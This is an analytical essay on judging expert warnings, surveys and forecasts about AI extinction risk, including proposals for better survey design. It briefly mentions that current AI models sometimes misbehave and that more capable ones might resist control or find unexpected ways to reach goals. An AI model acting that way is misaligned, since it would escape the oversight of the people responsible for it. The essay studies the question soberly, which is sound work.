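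Not all nine fit the headline. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know what his probabilities were "on literal extinction", though he thought AI could go badly in several ways and found the current pace terrifying. In a survey, his answer would have counted as undetermined. Wang's remark about her peers is closer to evidence about the field, but people tend to choose peers who think as they do, and an alignment team is not a typical sample of a company's staff.

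The timing of the posts also skewed who wrote them. Researchers who agreed with Coxon had a reason to write that week, because millions of people were reading and colleagues were already speaking up. Those who thought the risk was negligible had little to gain from saying so to a frightened public, and might have looked callous. Like the rapid early growth of Pacing the Frontier, the burst of posts is therefore poor evidence that alarm had suddenly grown.

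### What a motive can't settle

Someone who profits from a claim may still be right. A seller of smoke alarms who says houses catch fire is telling the truth, and so were the lawyers who earned fortunes by suing tobacco companies. But a profit motive affects how much we can learn from the person's making the claim.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is serious and then hears a warning. The table shows what their estimate should become, depending on how likely the speaker was to give that warning. The percentages are invented.

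| Who gives the warning | Chance of warning if the danger is serious | Chance of warning if it isn't | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert with nothing at stake | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Someone who gains from alarm | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Someone who would warn in any case | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Someone who loses from alarm | 10% | 1% | 71% |

A warning from someone who would give it whether or not the risk was real leaves the estimate at 20%. The speaker's bias can't push it lower, so "they would say that" is a reason to ignore a warning but not to believe its opposite. The same reasoning applies to reassurance from Nvidia, which can be ignored but isn't evidence of danger.

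The last row shows why courts and historians value statements against interest. Coxon's resignation is partly such a statement. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation there. (Fortune's headline gives him three years at the lab, but that figure includes his time at OpenAI.) But he still owns OpenAI shares, which could rise if frightening talk is good advertising, and he gained an enormous audience. Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, and that he worried about what pressure would do in future. This may count for more than his finances, because it weakens his own accusation that neither company was acting responsibly, and someone who only wanted to do damage would have left it out.

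Thomas wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. He may well mean it, but nobody can offer him that trade, so he gives up nothing by saying so. Hubinger's post is more telling. To market its product, a company might boast that it could be dangerous, but marketing would hardly explain why the head of alignment science admitted that there is no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Even so, the admission could help his team get more money and staff.

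Comparing what people say in private with what they say in public is a better test, and it finally exposed the tobacco industry. In 1963 Brown & Williamson's lawyer, Addison Yeaman, wrote in a confidential memo that nicotine is addictive. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they believed it wasn't. If AI warnings were marketing, private opinion would be calmer than public opinion. Coxon says the opposite, that executives who sound measured in the press express fear among themselves, but nobody else can check his account of those conversations.

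In February 2015, Altman wrote publicly that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Three months later, he wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first, according to emails released in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The two statements are consistent, and both predate OpenAI. But the email also contains a business plan, which shows how easily fear and ambition can both be reasons for the same decision.

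Views that people expressed before they could profit from AI are useful for the same reason. Chivers notes that Christiano and Amodei wrote an influential paper on AI safety together in 2016, five years before Anthropic's founding. ESPAI's median estimate of the chance of extremely bad outcomes was already 5% that year, when few of the people surveyed could have expected to profit from selling AI. In 2023, the median was the same for respondents in industry and in academia. If owning shares made people more or less alarmed, we would expect those two groups to differ, though most industry respondents probably didn't work at the few companies whose staff became rich.

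What companies do after a warning can also help show whether they meant it, but Sacks's dare is better at confirming sincerity than at disproving it. A company that slowed down alone, at a real loss to itself, would give good evidence that it was sincere. One that didn't might be insincere, or it might believe that less careful rivals would overtake it, as Amodei argued about China. Karpf points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share listing. Altman did delay OpenAI's, citing safety work, but Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI commercially and the delay may have suited OpenAI for other reasons. Anthropic did keep its promise on evaluators. According to its *An update on independent evaluators*, in October it gave six METR staff employee-like access, with no power for Anthropic to veto their reports, though it kept the right to require narrow redactions. In November,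 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) proposed principles for legislation and described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken. These steps involved some sacrifice, but much less than falling behind would.

Finally, if people hold an opinion because it serves their employer, it ought to soften once they leave. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in June 2026 and still wrote in September that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 and still puts the risk at 10% to 20%, though he calls all such numbers wild guesses. Former staff can still have incentives, however. They often keep shares, as Mills points out, and anyone who publicly resigned over a danger would find it embarrassing to change their mind. The views of people who left for unrelated reasons, such as a better salary, would be better evidence,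 but reporters seldom ask for them.

LeCun dismissed extinction risk while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, when that view suited his employer, and he still dismisses it after leaving to found his own company. He and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award for the same line of research, and both appear to believe what they say, so checking their motives can't settle which of them is right.

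## What can agreement show about an event that has never happened?

Motives can't settle who is right about extinction, but the number of experts on each side might be a better guide. Most people trust a scientific consensus on vaccines or the age of the Earth without checking the evidence themselves. But experts have also agreed on things that were false. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, most doctors believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, while a minority blamed bacteria. In 1984 one of that minority, Barry Marshall, infected himself with the bacteria and then cured himself with antibiotics. He and Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize for their work.

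In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller traces the mistake to several unrelated causes. A prominent scientist had published what looked like a refutation of the bacterial theory. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive. And drug companies earned more from antacids that patients took for years than they would have from one course of antibiotics. These all favoured the acid theory whether or not it was true.

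Miller argues that agreement among experts is evidence for a claim when their knowledge explains the agreement better than luck, shared bias or a wish to look united. He gives three conditions for this, each a matter of degree: the experts share standards of evidence, different kinds of evidence seem to point to the same conclusion, and the experts are socially diverse, for example in background and financial interests.

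### Miller's conditions applied to AI

People can appear to share standards when they have only agreed on vague words. Miller's example is a 1994 United Nations document on population, drafted in Cairo, whose supporters could each interpret terms such as "reproductive rights" in their own way. Surveys have a similar weakness because respondents answer alone and may each understand a term differently, such as "disempowerment" in ESPAI. AI researchers also disagree about what counts as evidence. The sceptics in the eight-week project wanted demonstrations, while much of the case for extinction risk consists of long theoretical arguments.

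Miller compares a consensus based on converging evidence to a pattern that scientists see under several types of microscope. The pattern is probably real, because a fault in one type would not show up in the others. Climate science has this kind of support from temperature records and the physics of greenhouse gases. For AI, experiments show that current models sometimes misbehave, and theoretical arguments suggest that more capable ones would resist control. The two support each other up to a point, but the last step, from a loss of control to the death of every human, depends on argument alone.

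Diversity matters because studies can agree because of a shared bias. Miller imagines many kinds of study finding passive smoking harmless, all of them funded by tobacco companies. ESPAI does fairly well on financial interests, since respondents in industry and academia gave the same median. It does worse on background, since all its respondents had published at technical venues, and people who expect little from AI seldom make a career of it. In the XPT, superforecasters answering the same question gave a median about an eighth of the AI experts'.

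Under these conditions, agreement supports some claims about AI more than others. The 82% of ESPAI respondents who expected advanced systems to find unexpected ways to achieve goals were agreeing about something that rival companies and outside evaluators can observe. No such majority agrees on any particular probability of extinction, and the estimates do poorly on at least two of the three conditions. They could still be right, as Marshall was in 1984, when few doctors agreed with him. Miller stresses that when a consensus fails these conditions, the agreement adds no support of its own, but the experts' reasons may still be good.

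### Joint statements that hide disagreement

Experts may also decide to present a united view that they don't all hold. John Beatty's *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006) examines how leading geneticists, writing for a 1956 US National Academy of Sciences report, settled on a maximum acceptable dose of radiation. They disagreed strongly about which doses were safe. According to Miller's summary, they hid this because they feared that physicists would claim the subject if geneticists looked divided, and because they thought the public couldn't cope with scientific uncertainty. A passage from Beatty, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Masking Expert Disagreement*, compares the second reason to parents who settle their differences privately and give their children a single piece of advice.

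None of the geneticists had to lie, because a committee member can accept a figure as the group's position while privately preferring another, just as a cabinet minister can defend a decision after arguing against it. Readers are mistaken when they treat the group's position as what each member believes.

Signed statements on AI can hide disagreement in the same way. People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 90% could both sign the 2023 extinction statement, and a reader can't tell them apart. This can make experts look more or less worried than they are. Some signers of Pacing the Frontier feared much worse than its "emerging risks", so the joint text made them look calmer. A survey can show disagreement because nobody has to negotiate an answer, which is why ESPAI's respondents look divided.

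### Why 2,778 answers may count for ten

If everyone in a group blindly follows a guru, their agreement is no stronger evidence than the guru's own opinion. AI researchers think for themselves much more than that, but many have read the same papers, heard the same talks and watched the same models improve. If one of those sources is misleading, it will push their estimates in the same direction, and surveying more researchers won't correct the error.

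A standard piece of statistics shows how much this matters. Each person's error has a part that everyone shares and a part that is theirs alone. Let r be the average correlation between two people's errors, and let σ² be the variance of a single answer's error. The average of n answers then has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent answers has an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent opinions that n answers are worth:

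Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With ESPAI's 2,778 respondents and an r of 0.1, this is 2,778 / 278.7, or about 10. The r is an assumption, because nobody can measure it for extinction estimates without knowing the right answer.

| Assumed correlation between errors (r) | What 100 answers are worth | What 2,778 answers are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2,778 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 97 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 20 |
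| 0.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At an r of 0.1, going from 100 people to 2,778 adds the equivalent of less than one independent opinion. Adding another 100 people from a different background, whose errors were uncorrelated with the first group's, would add about nine. This is a statistical reason to care about Miller's diversity condition.

The wide spread of ESPAI's answers doesn't show that r, the correlation between respondents' errors, is low, because a shared error doesn't affect the spread. If the same bad argument raised everyone's estimate by five percentage points, the answers would be just as scattered. The usual margin of error, which analysts calculate from the spread, wouldn't include this error. If individual estimates are typically wrong by 20 points, the average of 2,778 estimates would typically be wrong by 0.4 points if their errors were independent,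 but by about 6 points if r were 0.1.

The formula describes how well the average estimates the risk itself. A large sample is still better than a small one for finding out what researchers think, even if they all read the same papers. The formula also holds the quality of each answer fixed, but Miller points out that people who depend on each other can divide up the work and correct each other's mistakes. This is an advantage in most sciences, but it is harder to find in the XPT, where months of discussion changed hardly anyone's mind.

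### What forecasters got right and wrong

Forecasters' records on settled questions offer another way to decide whom to trust. By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published that September, the Forecasting Research Institute compared those answers with the participants' 2022 forecasts.

AI had progressed faster than most of the forecasters expected. According to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, domain experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the results that AI achieved on four tests, and superforecasters had given 9.7%. The largest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given that a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

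The experts and superforecasters were too optimistic about at least one new technology, hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The median expert expected it to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, so their errors can't have been almost entirely shared.

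However, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The success of the no-change rule shows how a good track record can mislead. Someone who predicts every year that humanity will survive will have a perfect record whenever anyone checks it, whether the annual risk is one in a billion or one in fifty.

Later forecasts have mostly missed in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.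 In the 2024 round of ESPAI, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. If forecasters shared an error, we would expect many of them to be wrong in the same direction like this, despite their different training.

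Some forecasts of AI progress were accurate or too fast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that median forecasts for 2025 were close on most benchmarks, including FrontierMath (40% against an actual 40.7%), but 20 percentage points too low on one. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in their very fast scenario, *AI 2027*. They later raised that figure to about 75%. Superforecasters have also changed their views. In a LEAP survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did.

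### From capabilities to extinction

In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, and none was statistically significant. These data don't support the conclusion that the people who were right about AI progress are also right about extinction.

The speed of progress is only part of an extinction estimate. A forecaster might see a 30% chance that AI will far surpass humans this century, a 10% chance that people would then lose control of it, and a 10% chance that everyone would die as a result. Multiplying these gives an extinction estimate of 0.3%. If the results of 2026 persuade this forecaster to raise the first figure to 90%, the estimate triples to 0.9%, still well below the 3% median of the XPT's AI experts. The other two figures depend on control methods, politics and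 human resilience, which mathematics benchmarks don't test. Faster progress might raise those figures too, by leaving less time for safety work, but a good record on benchmarks doesn't show by how much.

Todd's results show a similar gap between capabilities and their effects. Most forecasters underestimated what AI could do but correctly expected that it would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment.

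The same question applies to AI forecasters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, and that researchers need to learn how this success declines on other kinds. Extinction is very different from a traditional forecasting question, so the success may not carry over to it.

### Can extinction probabilities guide policy?

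In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a reliable theory or a good forecasting record, but they think none of these can justify an estimate for extinction from AI.

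Scientists can estimate the probability of some events that have never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor accept estimates for asteroid impacts large enough to threaten humanity. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. None of these helps much in estimating how likely it is that anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and there is no theory to base an estimate on either.

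In their argument about records, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and only slightly. Showing reliably that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare events.

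That conclusion is too strong, because it depends on the mix of questions. If 300 unrelated questions were all about one-in-a-million events, the second forecaster would expect about three of them to happen. Very probably none would happen, whereas if each really had a 1% chance, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none. A test of rare events could therefore expose the habit fairly quickly. But skill at forecasting lightning strikes and plane crashes might not carry over to AI, so the lack of comparable cases is the stronger part of their argument.

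Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think that anyone who wants to restrict AI development therefore has to justify the risk estimates behind the restriction, and that surveys which only aggregate researchers' guesses should be ignored. They prefer policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates, even if the risk is negligible.

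Katja Grace answers this kind of criticism in the AI Impacts FAQ. She agrees that the forecasts are not highly reliable, but holds that even rough guesses refute the idea that nobody in AI is worried about extinction. She also argues that policymakers can't avoid guessing, because a government that leaves AI alone is betting that the danger is small. She thinks the stated guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that numbers make it possible to hold forecasters to account, though this can only work for forecasts of AI progress and not for forecasts of extinction itself.

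Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk. As one reader of the 2024 essay pointed out, if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how the two can be confident about which policies would raise it.

They have since focused more on what society should do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they expect the pace at which people and organisations change to limit how fast AI transforms society. They criticise people who rely mainly on slowing AI's capabilities, and want a broad set of defences centred on making society more resilient. This fits their earlier advice, since a more resilient society would be better off whether the chance of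 extinction is 5% or close to zero.

Grace and her critics disagree less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if they predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask to see the evidence. Grace thinks urgent, more dedicated analysis is often a better response to ESPAI's forecasts than acting on the exact numbers, which also amounts to asking for the evidence. Expert agreement can justify that analysis. It is enough that a substantial number of informed people take the risk seriously, even if their estimates are poor and they all read the same papers.

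### What a policy needs besides a probability

More expensive decisions depend much more on the exact number. The table compares two invented policies: a $10 billion research programme and a pause in AI development that costs the world economy $10 trillion. Each is assumed to cut the chance of extinction by a tenth, in a world of eight billion people.

| Chance of extinction without the policy | Expected deaths prevented | Research: cost per death prevented | Pause: cost per death prevented |
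|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 million | $250 | $250,000 |
| 0.38% | 3 million | $3,300 | $3.3 million |
| 1 in 30 million | 27 | $375 million | $375 billion |

The research would be well worth its cost at either the conference authors' 5% or the superforecasters' 0.38%, so a government could fund it without deciding which group is right. The pause also looks well worth its cost at 5%, but reasonable people could disagree about it at 0.38%. Members of the public gave a median of one in 30 million when asked for odds, and neither policy makes sense at that probability on these figures.

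The assumption that each policy cuts the risk by a tenth matters as much as the probability, and none of the surveys in this reference measures it. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that policymakers need to know what difference an intervention would make, and that it is unclear which human efforts are already factored into a single probability of doom. A pause might give researchers time to solve safety problems, or it might let less careful developers catch up and make extinction more likely.

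The table also includes only people alive today. Someone who cares equally about all the future generations that extinction would prevent might accept the pause even in the bottom row. Narayanan and Kapoor compare that reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward outweighs any doubt about whether God exists. Someone else might count among the harms of a pause the deaths of patients waiting for treatments that AI could have found sooner. AI researchers have no special authority on how to weigh those lives, even if they all agree.

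## How should the next survey or statement be designed and read?

Some proposals for governing AI would give expert opinion a formal role. The 2025 superintelligence statement makes scientific consensus a condition for lifting the ban it calls for. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) discusses a treaty whose limits would relax once a council of experts judged that the risk had fallen far enough. If such large decisions are going to depend on expert opinion, governments will need better measurements of it than existing surveys and statements provide. Researchers in other fields have solved parts of this problem.

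### Economists who answer under their own names

The Clark Center for Global Markets, at the University of Chicago's business school, has polled a panel of leading American economists since 2011. Economics Observatory's *How do the views of experts and the public differ on big policy questions* describes 41 members from a few elite departments, who receive policy statements by email about twice a month. They can agree or disagree, mildly or strongly, or vote "uncertain" or "no opinion". They also rate their confidence from one to ten and can add a comment. The center publishes each vote under the member's name and records members who don't respond as "Did Not Answer".

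A fixed list of members makes the response rate easy to calculate. Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, analysed 2,834 answers to 80 questions, about 86% of the 3,280 answers that the 41 members could have given. ESPAI's response rate was 15%. Members were not significantly more likely to skip one type of question than another, so they probably miss polls because they are busy, not because a topic puts them off.

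The panel also lets members vote "uncertain" when they know the subject but find the evidence ambiguous, and "no opinion" when the subject is too far from their expertise, according to the center's original explanation, reproduced in The Dangerous Economist's *Economists debate issues at new online policy forum* (2011). In the Clark Center's poll *AI and Productivity Growth*, Daron Acemoglu of MIT voted "uncertain" on whether AI would substantially raise income growth, with a confidence of six out of ten, meaning he was fairly sure that the answer was unclear.

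That poll also shows why the total should include undecided respondents. Only 46% of the panel took a side on the statement that AI will raise growth substantially. A journalist could truthfully report that 96% of those economists agreed, or that 44% of the whole panel did (0.46 × 0.96).

Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy (2016) point out in *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession* that the panel's members are not a random sample, since the center chose them from seven top departments. Many of the panel's statements were also "softball" items, such as one on the disadvantages of the gold standard. On 30% of the items, nobody took the side opposite to the most common view. An AI survey would also produce a consensus if its organisers filled it with easy questions, such as whether advanced systems might sometimes misbehave.

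Weighting answers by confidence, which the center does alongside the plain count, is also risky. Sievertsen and Smith, in *Male and female voices in economics*, found that women made up 21% of the panel but gave 14% of the strong opinions. Gordon and Dahl found that economists with Chicago doctorates rated their confidence about 1.5 points higher than otherwise similar colleagues with Berkeley doctorates. Confidence partly reflects temperament and training, so an AI survey should publish confidence ratings but not weight answers by them.

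A large advantage of publishing names is that other researchers can compare respondents' answers with their backgrounds. Gordon and Dahl found no liberal and conservative camps among a panel of economists. Van Gunten and colleagues later matched the panelists' votes to their careers, which was possible only because the votes were public. They found a modest but robust divide between supporters of free markets and supporters of government intervention, and it was related to the panelists' departments and party ties. But economists risk little by disagreeing about the minimum wage. An employee of an AI company who publicly put the chance of extinction at 30% might risk much more, and so might a professor whose colleagues find the subject embarrassing.

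Questions need careful wording even when experts answer them. The Clark Center usually sends its panel of economists a draft to check for problems, yet on a statement that inequality is a "major threat to capitalism", Angus Deaton commented, "Don't really agree, but even more hate to disagree." According to the center's *US Economic Experts Panel*, its polls since September 2022 have described the size of an effect with only two words, "substantial" and "measurable", each with a fixed meaning. Organisers should also commit to a publication date. The Clark Center (2022) asked the inequality questions in February 2020 for a conference, but the pandemic delayed it and the results stayed unpublished for two years.

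### A ten-second survey

In *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion and extent of agreement*, Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024) tried to raise the response rate by asking scientists to react to only one statement, that science has put it "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19. In June 2023 they invited 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries to click one of five options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". At nearly every institution, an academic who worked there sent the invitation, and the team sent one reminder.

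One short survey received 6,807 answers, a response rate of 33.9%, without paying anyone. A later survey of astrobiologists in the same format reached 44.6%. These rates are two to three times ESPAI's, though ESPAI's questionnaire took sixteen minutes and covered a stranger subject.

Overall, 93.2% agreed, which seems low for a fact that hardly any scientist disputes. Physicists, at 93.5%, were no less likely to agree than the rest. Vickers and colleagues suggest that some respondents object to the words "beyond reasonable doubt", click carelessly or enjoy being contrary. They treat 93% as a baseline, so a 93% result in a later survey with the same format would indicate a solid consensus.

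The results at Argentina's national research council show how much wording can matter. Only 78% agreed there with the statement that a virus causes COVID-19 "beyond reasonable doubt". Six months later the team wrote to the council's scientists again with a Spanish statement that scientific evidence shows that a virus causes COVID-19, and 142 of the 143 who answered agreed. The scientists had probably not changed their minds about the virus. The Spanish version of "beyond reasonable doubt" may have sounded odd, and some may have thought the colleague who invited them was testing their philosophy, because she had introduced herself as a philosopher. In an earlier trial, according to Coda Story, a question about the colour of grass set off a debate over whether colour is an objective property, which left the data nearly worthless.

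Agreement also fell as more people answered, from 95.2% after the first 4,505 responses to 93.2% at the end, which means about 89% of the last 2,302 people agreed. People who need a reminder evidently differ a little from people who answer at once, so those who never answer may differ more.

The method would need changes before it could be used to measure agreement on AI extinction risk. Vickers and colleagues left out scientists in industry, because most have no public email address, and had no data from mainland China. An AI survey with those gaps would miss many of the people who build the most advanced systems. A five-point scale also wouldn't show whether a respondent put the risk at 1% or 20%. The network itself may not last, since Linköping University (2025) reported that it had grown to 80 institutions and about 50,000 researchers but that its organisers were still looking for permanent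 funding.

### Disagreement in prose

Yoshua Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report 2026, more than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. Where the evidence is disputed, the report describes the competing views. On loss of control, for example, it says that some experts find the scenarios implausible, while others think them likely enough to deserve attention because the harm would be so severe. Unlike a survey, the report doesn't count votes, so it has no response rate.

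Prose can record why people disagree, which a percentage can't, and it avoids reporting an average that matches nobody's view. But "some experts" could mean three people or three hundred, and a reader can't tell whether the balance has shifted since the previous edition. The writers could easily fix this by having all the contributors vote anonymously on each disputed sentence and printing the count beside it, though the count would describe only the contributors, whom governments and the chair selected.

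### A better survey of extinction risk

A new survey could combine the economists' fixed lists with the ten-second survey's personal invitations and the Safety Report's attention to reasons. It should have a separate sample for each kind of expert: conference authors, staff at frontier companies, AI safety researchers, superforecasters, and scholars of pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers should publish how they drew up each list and report each group's response rate and results separately. They shouldn't publish a combined figure, because it would depend on how many people they invited from each group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* already reports separate results for 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 skilled forecasters and 401 members of the public.

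Company staff would be the hardest to reach. An employee at each company could send the invitations, as the local academics did for Vickers and colleagues. An outside body could collect the answers so that no employer could see them.

Every respondent would answer two main questions:

- What is the probability that, by the end of 2100, all humans have died and AI was a main cause?
- What is the probability that, by the end of 2100, humans are alive but have permanently lost control over their future, and AI was a main cause?

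The two outcomes can't both be true on the same date, so the two answers can be added. The instructions should tell respondents to allow for what governments and companies are likely to do, so that nobody assumes a world without safeguards. Repeating both questions for 2035 would test the warnings of September 2026, several of which concerned the next decade. A random fraction of conference authors should get ESPAI's old combined question instead, so that the new results can be compared with the series that began in 2016.

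"Permanently lost control" will still mean different things to different people. The survey could describe a few futures, such as one in which machines govern and keep everyone healthy and entertained, and ask whether each one counts.

The next survey should randomly assign half of each large group to answer in percentages and the other half to answer as "1 in X". Within each format, a random half should also see a list of rare events. These four versions would separate the effect of the format from the effect of the list, which the XPT organisers' experiment with the public tested together. With 1,000 people answering in each format, the survey would usually detect a true difference of about six percentage points in the share giving at least a 10% chance. Large surveys routinely assign people to different versions at random. For example, the Pew Research Center (2026) randomly assigned its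 panelists to one of two forms in a February survey about AI.

All four versions should also include a question with a known answer, such as the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. If people who answer in percentages put that at 1% when the true figure is about 1 in 50,000, readers will know to be careful with their low estimates of extinction risk.

Respondents should be able to choose "no basis for an estimate", and the organisers should count that answer separately from skipped questions. Pollsters often merge the two. Pew combines "don't know" answers and refusals in its data, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reports them together as "not sure", although it rightly keeps them in the total. Suppose 1,000 researchers respond, 300 choose "no basis" and 280 give extinction at least a 10% chance. The report should state both that 28% of all respondents gave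 at least 10% and that 40% of those who gave a number did.

We should expect many people to choose "no basis". Gordon and Dahl found that economists were 25 percentage points less likely to be uncertain about a question with a large research literature than about one with none, and the literature on AI extinction is small and mostly theoretical. Some people may also choose "no basis" to save effort. Offering the option to only a random three quarters of the sample would show how people answer without it. If the share answering exactly 5% or 50% is much higher in the group without the option, many of the people giving those answers probably mean "I don't know".

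People who disagree about the risk should write the questions together, so that sceptics like Dietterich have less reason to refuse. If the two sides can't agree on a wording, each can write its own, and each version can go to a random half of the sample. Outsiders should then test the draft. AI Impacts has people explain aloud what they think each question means as they take its survey, which is a good way to catch problems the writers are too close to notice.

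Before sending the first invitation, the organisers should publish their choice of headline figure, how they will treat "no basis" answers and the publication date. Otherwise they could choose among several figures after seeing the data. Vickers and colleagues show four ways to calculate an agreement score from the same answers, depending on whether the analyst drops neutral votes and whether strong opinions count double. Organisers can still change a registered plan, but registering it lets readers see what changed. Vickers and colleagues registered theirs, then changed the statement and enlarged the sample, and listed both changes in the paper.

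The money for the next survey should come from funders who want different answers, such as a charity worried about extinction, a public science agency and a technology company. Open Philanthropy funded the research in Karger and Kuusela (2026), *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. That doesn't make the research biased, but readers would more easily trust a survey that no single donor could have cancelled. No funder should see the results before the public does.

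Anyone should be able to download the individual answers, with enough detail removed to protect respondents. Vickers and colleagues left out any combination of field and institution with fewer than ten scientists. The same rule would hide the answers of a six-person safety team at a small company, which is acceptable. Since outsiders couldn't look up an anonymous respondent's career, the survey should ask about shareholdings, past employers and when the respondent first became interested in AI risk.

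### Paying to hear from the silent majority

None of these improvements deals with the people who don't respond. Statisticians have had a remedy since 1946, when Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed following up a random sample of non-respondents with much more effort. If r is the share who answer at first, p₁ the share of them who are concerned, and p₂ the share found in the follow-up, then:

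Estimate = r × p₁ + (1 − r) × p₂

Suppose the organisers invite 2,000 conference authors and 600 (30%) answer. Of these, 240 (40%) give extinction at least a 10% chance. The organisers then pick 200 of the 1,400 non-respondents at random and offer each $500 to answer. If all 200 answer and 50 (25%) give extinction at least a 10% chance, the estimated share of all invitees who do so is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 29.5%.

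The follow-up group is small but counts for 70% of the result, because each member stands for seven people who didn't answer. Chance alone could therefore move the estimate by four or five percentage points, so the true share among all conference authors is probably between 25% and 34%. This range is much wider than the margin of error in a survey of thousands, but unlike that margin, it accounts for people who didn't answer. The organisers could also correct the median by counting each follow-up answer seven times.

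The organisers have to choose the 200 at random. If they instead wrote to the non-respondents they knew personally, or stopped once 200 had replied, the formula would give a precise-looking estimate based on an unrepresentative group of non-respondents.

Some of the 200 will also refuse. Suppose 120 answer, and 30 of them (25%) are concerned. The 80 who refuse represent 28% of everyone invited (0.7 × 0.4), and their views are unknown. The overall share concerned is 22.5% if none of the 80 are concerned and 50.5% if all of them are. The table shows how this range depends on the response to the follow-up, ignoring chance variation.

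| Share of the follow-up group who answer | Lowest possible share concerned | Highest possible share concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29.5% | 29.5% |
| 80% | 26% | 40% |
| 60% | 22.5% | 50.5% |
| 30% | 17% | 66% |
| No follow-up | 12% | 82% |

The gap between the two columns is the share of people who refuse twice, which is (1 − r) multiplied by the share of the follow-up group who refuse. Müller and Bostrom's follow-up got three replies from 28 people, and one that did no better would leave the gap almost as wide as it would be with no follow-up. An 80% response to the follow-up would narrow the gap from 70 points to 14.

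The organisers can also use the first two rounds to estimate how many of the people who refuse both times are concerned. If 40% of the early respondents are concerned and 25% of the follow-up group are, the share among the rest is probably lower still, just as agreement kept falling among late respondents in the COVID-19 survey. If it is 15%, the overall estimate would be about 27%. This is an extrapolation, and people may refuse for reasons unrelated to their initial reluctance, so the organisers should publish the full range beside it.

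The follow-up to people who ignored a long questionnaire should be short. An email from a colleague, asking one question with a few ranges to choose from, might persuade more of them to reply than money would. ESPAI's organisers offered $100 in an earlier round, and it didn't seem to raise the response rate. The early respondents should see the same short question at the start of their survey, because otherwise a difference between the two groups' answers might come from the format.

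### Costs and objections

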